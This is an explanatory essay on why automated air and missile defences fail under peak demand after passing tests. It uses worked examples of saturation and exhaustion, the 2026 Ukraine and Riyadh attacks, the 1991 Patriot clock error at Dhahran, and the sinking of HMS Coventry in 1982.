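# Why automated defence systems fail under peak demand after passing their tests

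## How automated defences work and what peak demand does to them

An automated defence combines sensors, computers and weapons or switches to detect a threat and act against it faster than people could on their own. Examples include missile batteries around cities, the combat systems of warships, relays that disconnect a damaged power line before the problem spreads, and software that moves work away from broken machines in a data centre. Engineers test these systems mostly in calm conditions, with few targets, working equipment and rested staff. People need them most under peak demand, when there are many targets, the system has been running continuously for a long time, equipment is damaged, or an attacker has studied the defence and adapted to it.

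Defences with good test records have failed at peak demand, sometimes with many deaths. Some had a defect that nobody had found. Others worked as their designers intended but had too little time or too few missiles. Telling these cases apart requires knowing what a defence does in an ordinary engagement.

### One engagement, step by step

Air defence is the clearest example, and its best-known system is the Patriot, an American surface-to-air missile system. It first saw combat in the 1991 Gulf War, according to Reuters' *What is the Patriot missile system and why are supplies depleted worldwide?* (2026). One site normally has one or perhaps two radars, two command systems and four to six launchers, according to the defence analyst Francis Tusa in The National's *Saudi Arabia faces challenge of repeated and simultaneous attacks* (2026). A rocket lifts a ballistic missile, which then falls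 at very high speed along a largely predictable path. Defenders have minutes or seconds to respond, according to the headline summary of Associated Press' *Why Russia's ballistic missiles are increasingly getting through Ukrainian defenses* (2026).

The radar must first detect the missile. It sends out pulses and receives echoes from everything in the way, including birds, hills and rain. Software compares each echo with a threshold and discards the weak ones, without a person reviewing each decision. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but makes the radar more likely to miss small or distant targets.

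A single echo gives little more than a position, so the computer next has to track the object. It links successive echoes to estimate speed and direction, predicts where the object will be a moment later, and searches there for the next echo. If the prediction is too far off, the next echo falls outside the search area and the computer loses the track, even though the radar can still detect the object.

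The third step is identification. The software compares the object's speed, height and route with stored profiles. It also sends a radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, an exchange called identification friend or foe (IFF). If there is no answer, the object may be an enemy or a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder. People are more involved here than in the first two steps, but they mostly judge a symbol on a screen that the software has already labelled.

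To assign a weapon, the computer works out where each missile will land, which launchers can reach it, and how late they can fire and still intercept it. It ranks the targets using these results and what the battery must protect, which commanders enter beforehand.

The firing step shows most clearly whether a person makes the decision. In the Patriot's semi-automatic mode, an operator releases each interceptor, while in its automatic mode the computer fires unless the operator stops it. In both modes, the interceptor needs guidance in flight, which occupies part of the radar's and the computer's capacity until the engagement ends. The share of capacity that one engagement occupies is called a channel.

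Finally the radar and the crew assess the result. If the missile is intact and time remains, they can fire again.

People therefore make most of their decisions in this sequence before the attack, when they choose the mode, the rules for identification, the list of things to protect and the battery's position. During the attack, an operator has a few seconds to veto the system's decision and little besides the display to go on. The other kinds of automated defence run a similar loop with even less human involvement. For example, a protective relay on a power line measures the current, detects the pattern of a short circuit and opens a breaker in a fraction of a second.

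### Faults, failures and what a test measures

Engineers distinguish a fault, which is a defect in a system, from a failure, which occurs when the system does not do its job. A failure can come years after the fault that causes it was introduced. For example, a tracking program might have memory for 100 objects and no way to handle more. The fault is present from delivery, but every exercise with 20 targets goes well, and the program fails only when a 101st object appears. Engineers call this a latent fault because it has no visible effect until particular conditions activate it.

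Whether testers find it depends on the operational profile, which is the mix of situations a system meets in use, with how often each occurs. A test measures how often the system fails under the profile of the test. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a defence fails once in 1,000 calm engagements and once in every two engagements at peak demand, and that one engagement in 1,000 happens at peak demand. The overall failure rate is

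$$0.999 \times 0.001 + 0.001 \times 0.5 \approx 0.0015,$$

or about one failure in 670 engagements. That is a fine record for a system that fails half the time when it matters.

Backups help less than one might expect because their failures may not be independent. Two failures are independent if one doesn't change the probability of the other, and the probability of both is then the product of the two probabilities. If each of two interceptors misses 20% of the time and the misses are independent, both miss 4% of the time. But if the misses come from a wrong position supplied by the radar that guides both interceptors, the second will nearly always miss when the first does, and the pair is hardly better than one. These are correlated failures, which occur together more often than independence predicts. The radar error is their common cause, a single fault or condition that makes several components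 fail at once. A Patriot site with six launchers and one radar still depends on that radar however many launchers are added. Common causes have a separate formula, which is relevant to the missed interceptions over the Israeli towns of Dimona and Arad in 2026.

### Saturation, exhaustion and malfunction

News reports often describe a defence as "overwhelmed" without saying how. In saturation, targets arrive faster than the defence can process them. In exhaustion, it runs out of interceptors or another stock. In a malfunction, a fault makes the defence fail even though it has enough time and interceptors. These failures need different remedies: more channels for saturation, more interceptors for exhaustion, and finding the fault for a malfunction.

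Saturation is easiest to see with numbers, and the ones that follow are invented. A battery has 4 channels. Each engagement takes 15 seconds, and the targets stay within reach for 60 seconds. Each channel can handle 60 / 15 = 4 targets in that window, so the battery can handle 4 × 4 = 16. Let the ordinary miss rate be 10%. Leakage, the share of attacking objects that get through, is then 10% for any attack of up to 16 targets. For a larger attack of *n* targets it is

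$$L(n) = 1 - \frac{0.9 \times 16}{n},$$

because the battery can hit 14.4 targets on average and no more, however many arrive.

| Targets | Engaged | Expected to get through | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 0.8 | 10% |
| 16 | 16 | 1.6 | 10% |
| 17 | 16 | 2.6 | 15% |
| 20 | 16 | 5.6 | 28% |
| 32 | 16 | 17.6 | 55% |

The battery can engage at most 16 targets, and each one it engages has a one-in-ten chance of getting through. Any target beyond the sixteenth is not engaged and always gets through. With 32 targets, that is half of them. A thousand tests with 8 targets each would measure the 10% figure very precisely but would not show that performance drops above 16 targets.

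A test with 8 targets might make the battery look even better than that, because the battery has 8 engagements to spare and a sensible crew would fire twice at each target. If the misses are independent, leakage falls to 1%. Leakage then rises from 1% in the test to 10% at 16 targets and 55% at 32, even though nothing is wrong with the battery. In practice, targets do not arrive all at once and engagements vary in length, which would make the threshold less sharp but would not remove it.

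Exhaustion depends on the total number of targets rather than how fast they arrive. A battery with 40 interceptors that fires two at each target can engage 20 targets, whether they come in one minute or over 20 nights. The channels are free again a minute after a saturating attack, but an empty launcher stays empty until somebody delivers more missiles.

### Ukraine's night without a ballistic interception

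On the night of 5 to 6 July 2026, Russia fired 23 Iskander-M ballistic missiles and six fast Zircon and Oniks missiles at Ukraine, and the defenders stopped none of them. These Ukrainian Air Force figures appear in a Bloomberg analysis published by The Straits Times, *Ukraine now struggles to intercept ballistic missiles, data show*. Ukrainian crews did much better against slower weapons that night, shooting down 37 of 39 cruise missiles and shooting down or suppressing 326 of 351 drones, according to The Kyiv Independent's *'We have nothing to use'* (2026).

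President Volodymyr Zelensky blamed a shortage of interceptors, and Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to the defence minister, said Ukraine had nothing left to use against ballistic missiles. Both men had an interest in saying so because Ukraine was asking its allies for more interceptors, and Kyiv does not publish its stocks.

A comparison with an attack three weeks earlier still supports them. On 15 June Russia fired 34 ballistic missiles, 19 of them at Kyiv. The city's Patriot batteries intercepted 15, along with five of six Zircons, as The Kyiv Independent's *As Patriot missiles run low, Ukraine scrambles for alternatives* (2026) reported. A shipment of Patriot interceptors had arrived shortly before. The load on Kyiv was somewhat heavier in July, but saturation cannot easily explain a fall from 20 interceptions to zero. A saturated defence still hits as many targets as it has capacity for,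 so the invented battery above hits about 14 whether 20 targets come or 200. Zero interceptions suggests that the batteries had nothing to fire or that something broke, and none of these accounts mentions a breakdown.

Bloomberg's analysts found that Ukraine's interception rates broadly rose after announced Patriot deliveries, which is also consistent with the defences running out of interceptors. They added that Russia had been putting more Iskander missiles into each attack for three months, which may explain part of the decline in interception rates. Both explanations can be true, because larger attacks also empty the launchers faster.

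The shortage continued. In early August Ukraine intercepted no missiles during another large overnight attack, Raufoglu reported in *Ukraine Critically Short Of Air Defenses* for Radio Free Europe. From September to November it stopped 26, or about 8%, of Russia's ballistic and hypersonic missiles, according to Air Force data cited in The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine intercepted only 8% of Russian ballistic missiles in recent months* (2026). This is unsurprising given the production figures. Lockheed Martin builds 650 of the relevant interceptors a year, while Ukrainian intelligence estimates that Russia builds about 120 ballistic missiles a month, or 1,440 a year. Even if Ukraine received every interceptor and none missed, it could stop fewer than half of those missiles.

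Running low on interceptors also changes what people ask the defence to do. *Iran Has Figured Out How to Overwhelm U.S. Air Defenses* (Turse, 2026) quotes an American official who said that Iranian attacks mixing drones and ballistic missiles had overwhelmed the defences at US bases. The official also said that stocks were so low that US forces were letting some missiles pass when they judged that no American lives were at risk. Statistics count these missiles as leakage, but they reflect a commander's decision and the size of the stockpile, and are not evidence of how well the radar or software worked.

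### The attack on Riyadh airport

On 10 October 2026, missiles fired by the Houthis, the Iran-backed rebel movement in Yemen, struck King Khalid International Airport in Riyadh, killing 13 people and wounding more than 300. None of the three labels can be applied to this case with confidence.

Two regional officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that a Saudi investigation had initially found that the Houthis sent drones first to open the way for a mix of cruise and ballistic missiles (*Saudis probe how defense systems failed to stop deadly Houthi attack*, The Korea Times, 2026). That sequence suggests saturation, but investigators also wanted to know why the defences had given no earlier warning of weapons that flew more than 1,000 kilometres. Late warning could point to a malfunction, a gap in radar coverage or missiles flying too low for the radars to pick out. The Houthis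 also have warheads that change direction in flight. These make working interceptors miss more often, which can defeat a defence even when it is not saturated, exhausted or faulty.

Outside analysts disagreed as well. In The National, Nawaf Obaid of King's College London said that Saudi Arabia did not lack air defences and that no existing system could guarantee to stop repeated, simultaneous attacks with different weapons. Lynette Nusbacher, a former military intelligence officer, said in the same article that Patriot and Thaad, an American system that intercepts at higher altitude, were not available in sufficient numbers. Saudi officials told the Wall Street Journal much the same, according to The Times of Israel's *Saudi Arabia said low on interceptors to thwart mounting Houthi missile attacks* (2026), and the kingdom was moving batteries around the country to cover its most important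 sites. But on 29 November the spokesman of the Saudi-led coalition, Turki al-Maliki, denied any shortage in remarks to Reuters, reported in Shorouk News' *متحدث التحالف* ("Coalition spokesman"). A government at war has reason to deny a shortage whether or not it has one, so his denial is weak evidence.

In October, Gulf News reported that the exact sequence of the attack, and whether the saturation was deliberate, were still under investigation. New totals were published in late November, but the inquiry had still not reported a result. The National's *Saudi Arabia shoots down 90 per cent of Houthi missiles* (2026) cites an assessment by Project Aurorah, a surveillance platform that Obaid founded, which found that Saudi forces destroyed 252 of at least 278 missiles and drones between 27 June and 27 November, and that 26 hit the ground directly. Debris from intercepted weapons caused another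 17 impacts, so the 9% leakage rate understates how much reached the ground.

The more serious problem with the 90% figure is the pattern of attacks behind it. The 278 weapons over five months average fewer than two a day. A system can have an excellent average over many small attacks, but that is almost no evidence of how it performs on the one night with a large mixed attack. The published totals do not separate small attacks from large ones.

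### How peak demand differs from a test

The most obvious difference between tests and real attacks is the number of targets. Trials with dozens of real missiles in the air at once are rare because live targets are expensive and test ranges are small. Engineers rely on simulation for the rest, but a simulation includes only the limits its developers knew about.

Targets also appear under different combinations of conditions. If ten conditions, such as rain, jamming or a friendly aircraft nearby, can each be present or absent, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, and thirty live firings can cover at most thirty of them. Gulf defences had reportedly stopped large numbers of Iranian ballistic missiles early in the 2026 war, but Gulf News correctly concluded from events in Riyadh that a high interception rate against one pattern of attack does not guarantee the same rate against another.

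Damaged equipment and tired crews do more harm together than either does alone. The invented battery can just handle an attack of 16 targets, with 10% leakage. If one of its four channels is out of action, capacity falls to 12 and leakage rises to about 33%. The result is the same if all four channels work but a tired crew takes 20 seconds per engagement, because each channel then handles only three targets. With both problems at once, capacity falls to 9 and leakage rises to about 49%. A test programme that tried each problem separately, with 8 targets, would have found no rise in leakage in either case.

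When an attacker adapts, the operational profile depends on the defence. Russia sends small groups of ballistic missiles to places without advanced air defence and saves its large mixed attacks for Kyiv, according to the Bloomberg analysis. The National's *'One-a-night' Houthi missile tactic stretches Saudi defences* (2026) describes the Houthis instead firing single missiles night after night, which uses up interceptors and keeps crews on constant alert while sparing the Houthis' own stock of perhaps 100 to 200 ballistic missiles. No single night comes near saturation. Analysts disagree about how much of this is deliberate and how much is due to shortage on the Houthi side, but the effect on the defenders is the same. Past performance is a weak guide against an attacker who adapts, because the attacker will make more use of whatever the defence handles badly.

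Running time is the easiest difference to overlook. Nusbacher told The National that planners had not expected to use their most expensive interceptors so freely in a war lasting more than a few weeks. Long operation can also cause computer failures. Some overloads continue after their original trigger has gone, as in the Amazon Web Services outage of October 2025. Some errors are too small to notice in the first hour but keep growing until the computer is restarted, like the one that disabled a Patriot battery at Dhahran in 1991.

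## The Patriot failure at Dhahran in 1991

On the evening of 25 February 1991, three days before the Gulf War ended, Iraq fired a single ballistic missile at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia. It hit a building that housed American soldiers, killing 28 and wounding 98. Six Patriot batteries protected Dhahran's airfields and seaports. One was out of service. Another, Alpha Battery, was running and covered the area the missile entered, but did not fire.

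The missile was a Scud, a Soviet design that Iraqi engineers had lengthened to fly further and faster. The General Accounting Office (GAO), the audit agency of the American Congress, investigated the failure and traced it to an error in how the battery's computer calculated time (*Patriot Missile Defense*, 1992). The error grew the longer the computer ran, and Alpha's had been running for more than 100 hours.

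The attack used almost none of the battery's capacity. *Deadly Round-Off Error* (Saǧlam, 2016), a student paper that draws on press and technical accounts of the failure, states that a Patriot radar could track about 100 targets at once and manage nine engagements. Only one Scud was coming, so neither saturation nor exhaustion can explain the loss. The battery malfunctioned under a different kind of peak demand, four days of continuous running.

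### The range gate

After a Patriot's radar detected an object, the computer looked for the next echo in a small area called the range gate. If the object appeared inside the gate, the computer counted it as a confirmed Scud. It ignored echoes from elsewhere, so it treated a real missile outside the gate as a false alarm.

Alpha's operators were expecting the Scud because a unit further forward had tracked it, but Saǧlam reports that it never appeared on their screens. Major Larry Hollars, who commanded Alpha's battalion, watched on a monitor in an underground bunker as the missile came within about 20 miles of the air base, and saw that Alpha's radar was not tracking it. His statement is among the Army papers described in The Seattle Times' *Patriot Missile's Tragic Failure Might Have Been Averted*.

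To place the gate, the computer multiplied the missile's velocity by the time since the last detection and added the result to the last position. An error in that time therefore moved the gate along the missile's path by the error times the missile's speed.

### How the clock error grew

The Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second from the moment the system started. After 100 hours the count stood at 3,600,000. To convert the count to seconds, the computer multiplied it by one tenth, which has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form:

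$$0.1 = 0.0001100110011001100110011\ldots_2$$

The group 0011 repeats for ever, and the computer's registers held only 24 bits. GAO's numbers fit a register that kept 23 digits after the point, presumably with the remaining bit for the sign. Cutting off the other digits loses

$$0.1 - 0.00011001100110011001100_2 = 0.1 \times 2^{-20} \approx 0.000000095$$

seconds at every tick. Over 100 hours the loss is

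$$3{,}600{,}000 \times 0.0000000954 \approx 0.343 \text{ seconds}.$$

GAO published a table of the effect, and these are its most important rows:

| Time running | True time (s) | Computer's time (s) | Error (s) | Shift of the gate (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 28,800 | 28,799.9725 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 hours | 72,000 | 71,999.9313 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 100 hours | 360,000 | 359,999.6567 | 0.3433 | 687 |

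(The original has a misprint in the computer's time at 100 hours. The value here is the one that agrees with the error beside it.)

Israeli crews had measured a shift of 20% of the gate after 8 hours. If that shift was 55 metres, the whole gate was about 275 metres wide, and a target would fall outside it once the gate had shifted by half its width, or about 137 metres. The table shows a shift of this size at 20 hours. After 100 hours, Alpha's gate was centred 687 metres from the Scud, five times the distance from the gate's centre to its edge.

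The table's figure of 687 metres does not match the speed that GAO gives for the Scud, about Mach 5 or 3,750 miles per hour (1,676 metres per second). At that speed, an error of 0.3433 seconds comes to only 575 metres. The table implies a speed of about 2,000 metres per second, which other sources support. *Operation Desert Storm* (Davis, 1992), a GAO director's testimony to Congress, gave 6,500 to 7,200 feet per second, or roughly 1,980 to 2,195 metres per second. *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999), a review by an American Physical Society panel, used 2,000 metres per second for the altitude at which Patriots met Scuds. At either speed, the Scud was far outside the gate.

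### A correction applied in only some places

Most retellings stop at this arithmetic, but it doesn't explain the failure. The computer had no need to know how long it had been running. It needed the time between two radar pulses, and if both times are too small by the same tiny proportion, the difference between them is nearly right. The computer scientist Robert Skeel, in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, published in *SIAM News* in July 1992, raised this objection. Let *t*₁ and *t*₂ be the true times of the two pulses and ε = 2⁻²⁰ the proportion lost. With both times truncated, the computer gets

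$$(1-\varepsilon)t_2 - (1-\varepsilon)t_1 = (t_2 - t_1) - \varepsilon(t_2 - t_1).$$

For pulses one second apart the error is about a millionth of a second, in which a Scud travels 2 millimetres.

Skeel made further inquiries and found out why the errors had not cancelled. The Patriot's software was about 20 years old, and programmers had modified it several times so that it could cope with fast ballistic missiles. At least one of these modifications added a subroutine that converted clock time to seconds more accurately. About half a dozen places in the program needed the subroutine, and the programmers did not insert it in all of them. As a result, the computer subtracted a truncated time for one pulse from an accurate time for another:

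$$t_2 - (1-\varepsilon)t_1 = (t_2 - t_1) + \varepsilon t_1.$$

The error now depends on *t*₁, the time since the computer started. After 100 hours it is 0.3433 seconds, so the calculated interval was too long by that amount, which would have put the gate too far along the missile's path.

Skeel does not name his informants, and GAO does not mention a partly applied correction. But equal errors in two times cancel when one is subtracted from the other, so the shift that the Israelis measured requires two times that were not equally accurate, whatever the subroutine's history. I would trust this algebra more than the details of who changed what.

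If Skeel is right, the Patriot failed because an improvement to its software was made in only some of the places that needed it. On his account, the old software was consistently imprecise, so it could have tracked a Scud even after 100 hours. The usual story of an old computer too imprecise for a modern war would then be misleading. The improvement also came before the repair that the Army released in mid-February 1991, since the Israelis had measured the shift before then.

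The fault would have been hard to catch in an ordinary test. The new subroutine worked and was more accurate than the code it replaced, so it would have passed a test on its own. After one hour of running, the complete system's gate had moved by 7 metres, less than 3% of its width. Hildreth (1992) noted in *Evaluation of U.S. Army Assessment of Patriot Antitactical Missile Effectiveness*, a Congressional Research Service study, that the Army reported complete success in its engineering tests of this version of the Patriot against missile targets. The system could have passed any number of one-hour tests and still been certain to fail on the fourth day.

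The fault also stemmed from an earlier design decision to measure time from start-up. Ladkin (2015), in *Causal Analysis of the 1991 Patriot Missile System Failure*, discusses a question from Martyn Thomas, a fellow safety specialist, who asked why the software did this. If it had measured time from the start of the current radar scan, for example, the numbers would have stayed small and even a poor conversion would have done no harm. A suitable number format would also have kept long running times accurate. Ladkin concluded that either change alone would have prevented the miscalculation, and that causal analysis gives no reason to call one omission more important than the other.

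### Two weeks between the warning and the strike

Raytheon had designed the Patriot to defend Europe against Soviet aircraft. A battery was supposed to operate for only a few hours in one place before moving to avoid detection. In the Gulf, the Army generally put batteries in permanent positions. When Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the Patriot could not engage the lengthened Scud, and Davis told Congress that the Army and its contractor had modified the software in less than a week. GAO counts six software modifications during the conflict, each of which took a battery out of service for at least an hour or two.

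On 11 February 1991 the Patriot Project Office, the Army office in Alabama responsible for the system, received the Israeli data showing the 20% shift after 8 hours. Its engineers confirmed a loss of accuracy and wrote a correction, which the office released on 16 February. On 21 February the office told Patriot users that "very long run times" could shift the range gate and that a software change was on its way, but it did not specify how long a "very long" run was.

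According to Saǧlam, the cassettes with the new software left the United States on 23 February and reached Riyadh the next day, without the highest delivery priority. The Army papers in The Seattle Times also give 24 February as the date the tape reached Saudi Arabia. According to GAO, the software arrived in Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the Scud struck. Army officials attributed the delay to the difficulty of arranging air and ground transport in wartime.

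The Seattle Times also reported that the technicians sent no alert to crews in the field, which conflicts with GAO's account of the 21 February message. GAO's account is probably better because it is more specific about what the message contained. The difference was small for a crew at Dhahran, since neither account includes an instruction to restart the computer after a certain number of hours.

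An instruction to restart the system regularly would have been enough. Restarting took 60 to 90 seconds and set the clock back to zero. A battery that restarted every 8 hours would have been off for about 0.3% of the time, and its range gate would never have shifted by more than 55 metres. Neighbouring batteries could have taken turns restarting.

### Why nobody worked out the 20-hour limit

The calculation needed only two numbers, and the Project Office had access to both. The gate moved by 20% in 8 hours, and its officials said that a Patriot would not track a Scud once the shift reached 50%. The shift grew in proportion to running time, so the limit was

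$$8 \times \frac{50}{20} = 20 \text{ hours}.$$

Army officials told GAO that they had considered the Israeli experience untypical. They assumed that other crews were not running their systems for 8 hours or more at a time, so they saw no need for more detailed guidance. The office apparently did not check this assumption by asking crews how long their systems had been on. The assumption had some basis, because crews usually did switch the computers off briefly after several hours, according to the Army papers. Alpha's crew did not, and the message of 21 February did not specify after how many hours a crew should do so.

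The technicians also regarded the shift as a minor loss of accuracy, less important than the other improvements they were working on. According to an Army report quoted in The Seattle Times, they considered the change insignificant because no related tracking problems had occurred before. This was reasonable for the first 20 hours, since a target somewhat off centre is only harder to track. But once the drift reaches the edge of the gate, the system loses the target completely. The officials had measured the drift after one period of operation and did not work out how long it would take to reach that limit.

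The Patriot also seems to have had no written limit on running time. Ladkin observed that GAO's account gives the impression that short running times were informally expected, but does not state that the system's requirements specified a maximum. Without a specified maximum, crews had no limit to stay within and testers had none to test.

### The missing recorders

The Israelis found the shift because they had attached data recorders to some of the Patriots they controlled. The Patriot had no built-in recorder, although many other air defence radars did. Portable recorders were available, but American commanders chose not to use them because they believed one could shut the system down without warning. Saǧlam, drawing on an article by the physicist Theodore Postol, reports that the Army had 14 portable recorders for 26 batteries in Saudi Arabia and Israel, and that a malfunction had occurred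 just after someone plugged one in.

A commander who expects a missile at any moment has good reason to avoid a recorder that might switch off the defence. But the few recordings Israel made, late in the war, revealed a fault shared by every battery with the same software. If more batteries had carried recorders from January, the Project Office might have learned of the shift earlier and would have had evidence of how long crews really ran their systems.

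The lack of recordings also limits what anyone can know about Dhahran, because what Alpha's computer did that evening has to be reconstructed from the code and the running time. Army investigators called the software error the most likely explanation, but concluded that the exact cause would never be known with certainty. GAO's staff checked the explanation independently by examining the tracking and engagement programs and some of the machine instructions. It is convincing because the known error was five times as large as it needed to be to cause the failure.

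After the war, the Project Office ran an endurance test to check that long running times did not cause other problems. The 28 deaths had shown that this kind of testing was missing. The test could not rule out failures unrelated to running time, such as those in which Patriots shot down friendly aircraft in 2003.

### How many Scuds the Patriots hit

The result at Dhahran was clear because the warhead exploded in a barracks, but the engagements in which Patriots did fire were much harder to score. About 80 Iraqi missiles reached Israel or Saudi Arabia, and Patriots engaged about 44 of them. On 15 February 1991 President George H. W. Bush told workers at the Raytheon factory that Patriots had intercepted 41 of 42 Scuds, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *New US House Committee Report Will Say Patriot Missile Failed* (1992). Sullivan and colleagues give the official success rate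 as 96% in March 1991, 69% in May and 59% in April 1992. The war had ended before the first of these figures, so only the scoring had changed.

The Patriot's own display was one source of error. The interceptor exploded near its target and sprayed metal fragments, and the computer then reported a "probable kill". The Army acknowledged in the House Committee on Government Operations' *Performance of the Patriot Missile System* that the fuse could set off the warhead at up to six times the distance at which the fragments were likely to work. The computer would still report a probable kill in those cases. The lengthened Scuds also tended to break up as they fell, and the committee found that at least 45% of the 158 Patriots fired had gone after debris or false targets.

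The Army's other main evidence was the absence of damage on the ground, which its analysts took as a sign that a Patriot had destroyed the warhead. That might have been reasonable in Israel, where investigators went out quickly after each attack. In Saudi Arabia, a single engineer did the work in 24 days spread over February and March, often visiting craters that people had already filled in, and his report covered about a third of the engagements there. A warhead could also have exploded in empty desert or failed to explode for reasons unrelated to the Patriot. Davis found that a photograph supposedly showing a disabled warhead was of a fuel tank, and that operators had several times reported destroying more warheads than Iraq had launched missiles.

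The Army and an Israeli assessment also defined success differently. The Army counted it as a success when a Patriot pushed a Scud off course and out of the defended area. The Israeli assessment counted any explosion on the ground as a failure. Moshe Arens, Israel's defence minister during the war, and Dan Shomron, its military chief of staff, later said that Patriots had intercepted at most one Scud over Israel.

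By April 1992 the Army claimed high confidence that Patriots had destroyed warheads in only 25% of the engagements, or about 11. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992) reported strong evidence, such as a recovered Scud with Patriot fragments in it, for 9% of the engagements, or about four. For the other 16% in the Army's count, the evidence was weaker, such as radar data showing that an interceptor had come close. Hildreth applied the Army's method and found sufficiently credible data at every step for only one claimed kill. The 9% is the share of engagements for which strong evidence survived. It is not a success rate, because Patriots may have destroyed other warheads without leaving such evidence.

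To work around the missing data, Postol, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and his colleague George Lewis studied television footage of Patriots exploding near Scuds. Postol classified 24 of the 31 attempts he could observe as clear misses. In the other seven, the fireball covered the Scud. He thought two or perhaps three of these were hits, though he saw no sign that any warhead had been destroyed. He argued that a Patriot exploding 100 metres from a warhead was a hundred times less likely to damage it than one exploding 10 metres away, because the density of fragments falls with the square of the distance.

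Postol's critics objected that television cameras record only 30 frames a second. A Scud at 2,000 metres per second travels about 67 metres between frames, so even a perfect interception can look as if the Patriot exploded behind its target. GAO's *Postol's Video Analysis* (1992) sided with the critics and concluded that the videos could not show how many Scuds the Patriots had hit or missed. A later rebuttal, *Response to Science & Global Security Article*, argued that Postol and Lewis's criteria for success virtually guaranteed a finding of failure.

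The objection about frame rate is correct for near misses, but Sullivan and colleagues showed why it does not rescue the clear ones. Let *d* be the distance the Scud travels between two frames and *N* the apparent miss distance measured in those steps. The camera could have caught the explosion up to one frame late, so the true miss distance is at least

$$d \times |N - 1|.$$

Postol and Lewis called an attempt a clear miss only if *N* was 3 or more. Each step was 67 metres, so in those cases the Patriot exploded at least 134 metres from the Scud, while its fragments were lethal at 5 to 10 metres. The panel's analysis deserves more weight on this point because GAO relied on interviews with experts and did not technically review the videos.

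The clear misses make a success rate near the Army's 59% hard to believe, but they do not establish the true rate. Even with their later work, Postol and Lewis had usable footage of only 27 to 29 of the 44 engagements. The panel did not try to estimate the rate itself. The Army was still keeping its scores for individual engagements secret in 1999, so the panel could not compare them with the videos.

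## The loss of HMS Coventry in 1982

During the Falklands War between Britain and Argentina, the Royal Navy sent two ships with different missile systems to guard the approaches to a landing site. The destroyer HMS Coventry had a long-range missile and the frigate HMS Broadsword a short-range one, so that each could cover the other's weakness. On 25 May 1982 four Argentine Skyhawk jets attacked them with free-fall bombs. Neither missile system hit a jet, and Coventry sank with the loss of 19 of its crew. Unlike the failure at Dhahran, where one error caused one battery to fail, this one involved two separately designed systems that failed within minutes of each other.

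### Two missiles and one radar picture

British troops had landed on 21 May at San Carlos Water, an inlet surrounded by hills. Captain Bill Canning, who commanded the frigate HMS Broadsword, described the day in his HMS Broadsword report of proceedings (1982). An estimated 35 to 40 aircraft attacked, but echoes from the land cluttered Broadsword's radar so badly that the ship fired only two missiles. Canning concluded that the ships' air defences could not cope in such confined water, and suggested stationing a destroyer and a frigate further out. The Navy had begun using such pairs earlier that month, after an Argentine missile wrecked the destroyer HMS Sheffield.

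Coventry provided the outer layer with Sea Dart, a missile that could shoot down aircraft 40 miles away, according to MercoPress' *How Argentines sank HMS Coventry* (2001), but only if the ship's Type 909 radar could lock on to them. That radar had trouble distinguishing low-flying aircraft from the land behind them. Broadsword provided the inner layer with Sea Wolf, a fast missile with a range of a few miles. The U.S. Naval Institute (1977) described it as designed to intercept aircraft, sea-skimming missiles and small supersonic weapons. An aircraft that flew too low for Sea Dart would have to come close to drop its bombs, where Sea Wolf could engage it.

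The destroyer Coventry depended on the frigate Broadsword for many of its targets, so the layers of defence were not fully separate. Broadsword's surveillance radar used the Doppler effect, the change in frequency of an echo from a moving object, to suppress echoes from land. It could therefore find aircraft that Coventry's radars missed, and Broadsword sent their positions to Coventry over a data link.

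The most detailed reconstruction of the loss is the HMS Coventry website's *25th May 1982*, which Damien Burke compiled from the board of inquiry's report, published accounts, and the testimony of crew members and Argentine pilots. The ships' position was a compromise. Burke writes that they asked to patrol further from land and got a line about 10 to 15 miles from Pebble Island. The Navy had previously assessed 15 miles as the minimum for a successful Sea Dart engagement against attacking aircraft. The position gave the ships at San Carlos an extra 30 miles of warning.

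The arrangement worked twice on 25 May before it failed. Coventry fired Sea Darts at 12:36 and 15:33 GMT, using Broadsword's radar contacts. Canning credited the ship with shooting down three aircraft, while Burke counts two, both Skyhawks. Burke says both had finished their attack runs and were climbing away towards Argentina when Broadsword's radar found them. The successes were therefore poor evidence of how Sea Dart would perform against jets approaching at wave height with an island behind them.

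The Royal Navy (2017) acknowledges that the earlier engagements also led to the next raid. Pilots who had escaped reported roughly where the ships were, and spotters on Pebble Island radioed an exact position. Argentina owned two destroyers of Coventry's class and knew the limits of their radar, so its planners chose a route that hid the jets behind land.

### The first pair of Skyhawks

According to Canning's report, the ships detected the raid at 17:56, 170 miles to the west, and lost it behind land ten minutes later. Broadsword found it again at 18:13. At about 18:17 two Skyhawks approached from the direction of Pebble Island, very low and very close together. Coventry could not get a Sea Dart firing solution and fired its guns, and the jets turned towards Broadsword.

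Canning thought the attacking pilots "should have been committing suicide". Sea Wolf had acquired a single target at 6.5 miles, with nothing in the way. The surveillance data computer then detected that there were two aircraft. The track it had been following no longer matched either one, and the system stopped pointing at the enemy. The crew went through the standard drills but could not get the target back in time. One bomb passed between the masts. Another bounced off the sea, came up through the flight deck and wrecked a helicopter, but did not explode.

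A simple calculation shows how one contact can become two. A radar cannot separate two aircraft flying side by side if they both fit within the width of its beam, which is roughly

$$w = R\theta,$$

where *R* is the distance and θ the angle of the beam in radians. Take an invented beam of 2 degrees, or 0.035 radians. At 6.5 nautical miles, about 12 kilometres, it is 420 metres wide, so two jets 100 metres apart return one echo. The beam narrows to 100 metres at a distance of about 2.9 kilometres, and the echo splits there even if neither pilot changes course. At an assumed 480 knots, the jets are then 12 seconds from the ship.

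According to Burke, the split happened when one pilot crossed in front of the other and widened the gap between them. In either case, the fault was that the computer lost both aircraft when it could have kept following one of them, and either would have been a proper target.

Broadsword had a second tracker and launcher, but they did not help. Edwards explained in *Seawolf Sitrep*, a 1986 article in the *Journal of Naval Engineering*, that frigates of this type had two trackers and two launchers, which took their targets from the same surveillance system. Canning wrote that the lost track took "both systems off the enemy", presumably meaning the forward and after systems. The shared surveillance system was a common cause of failure, like the single radar at a Patriot site.

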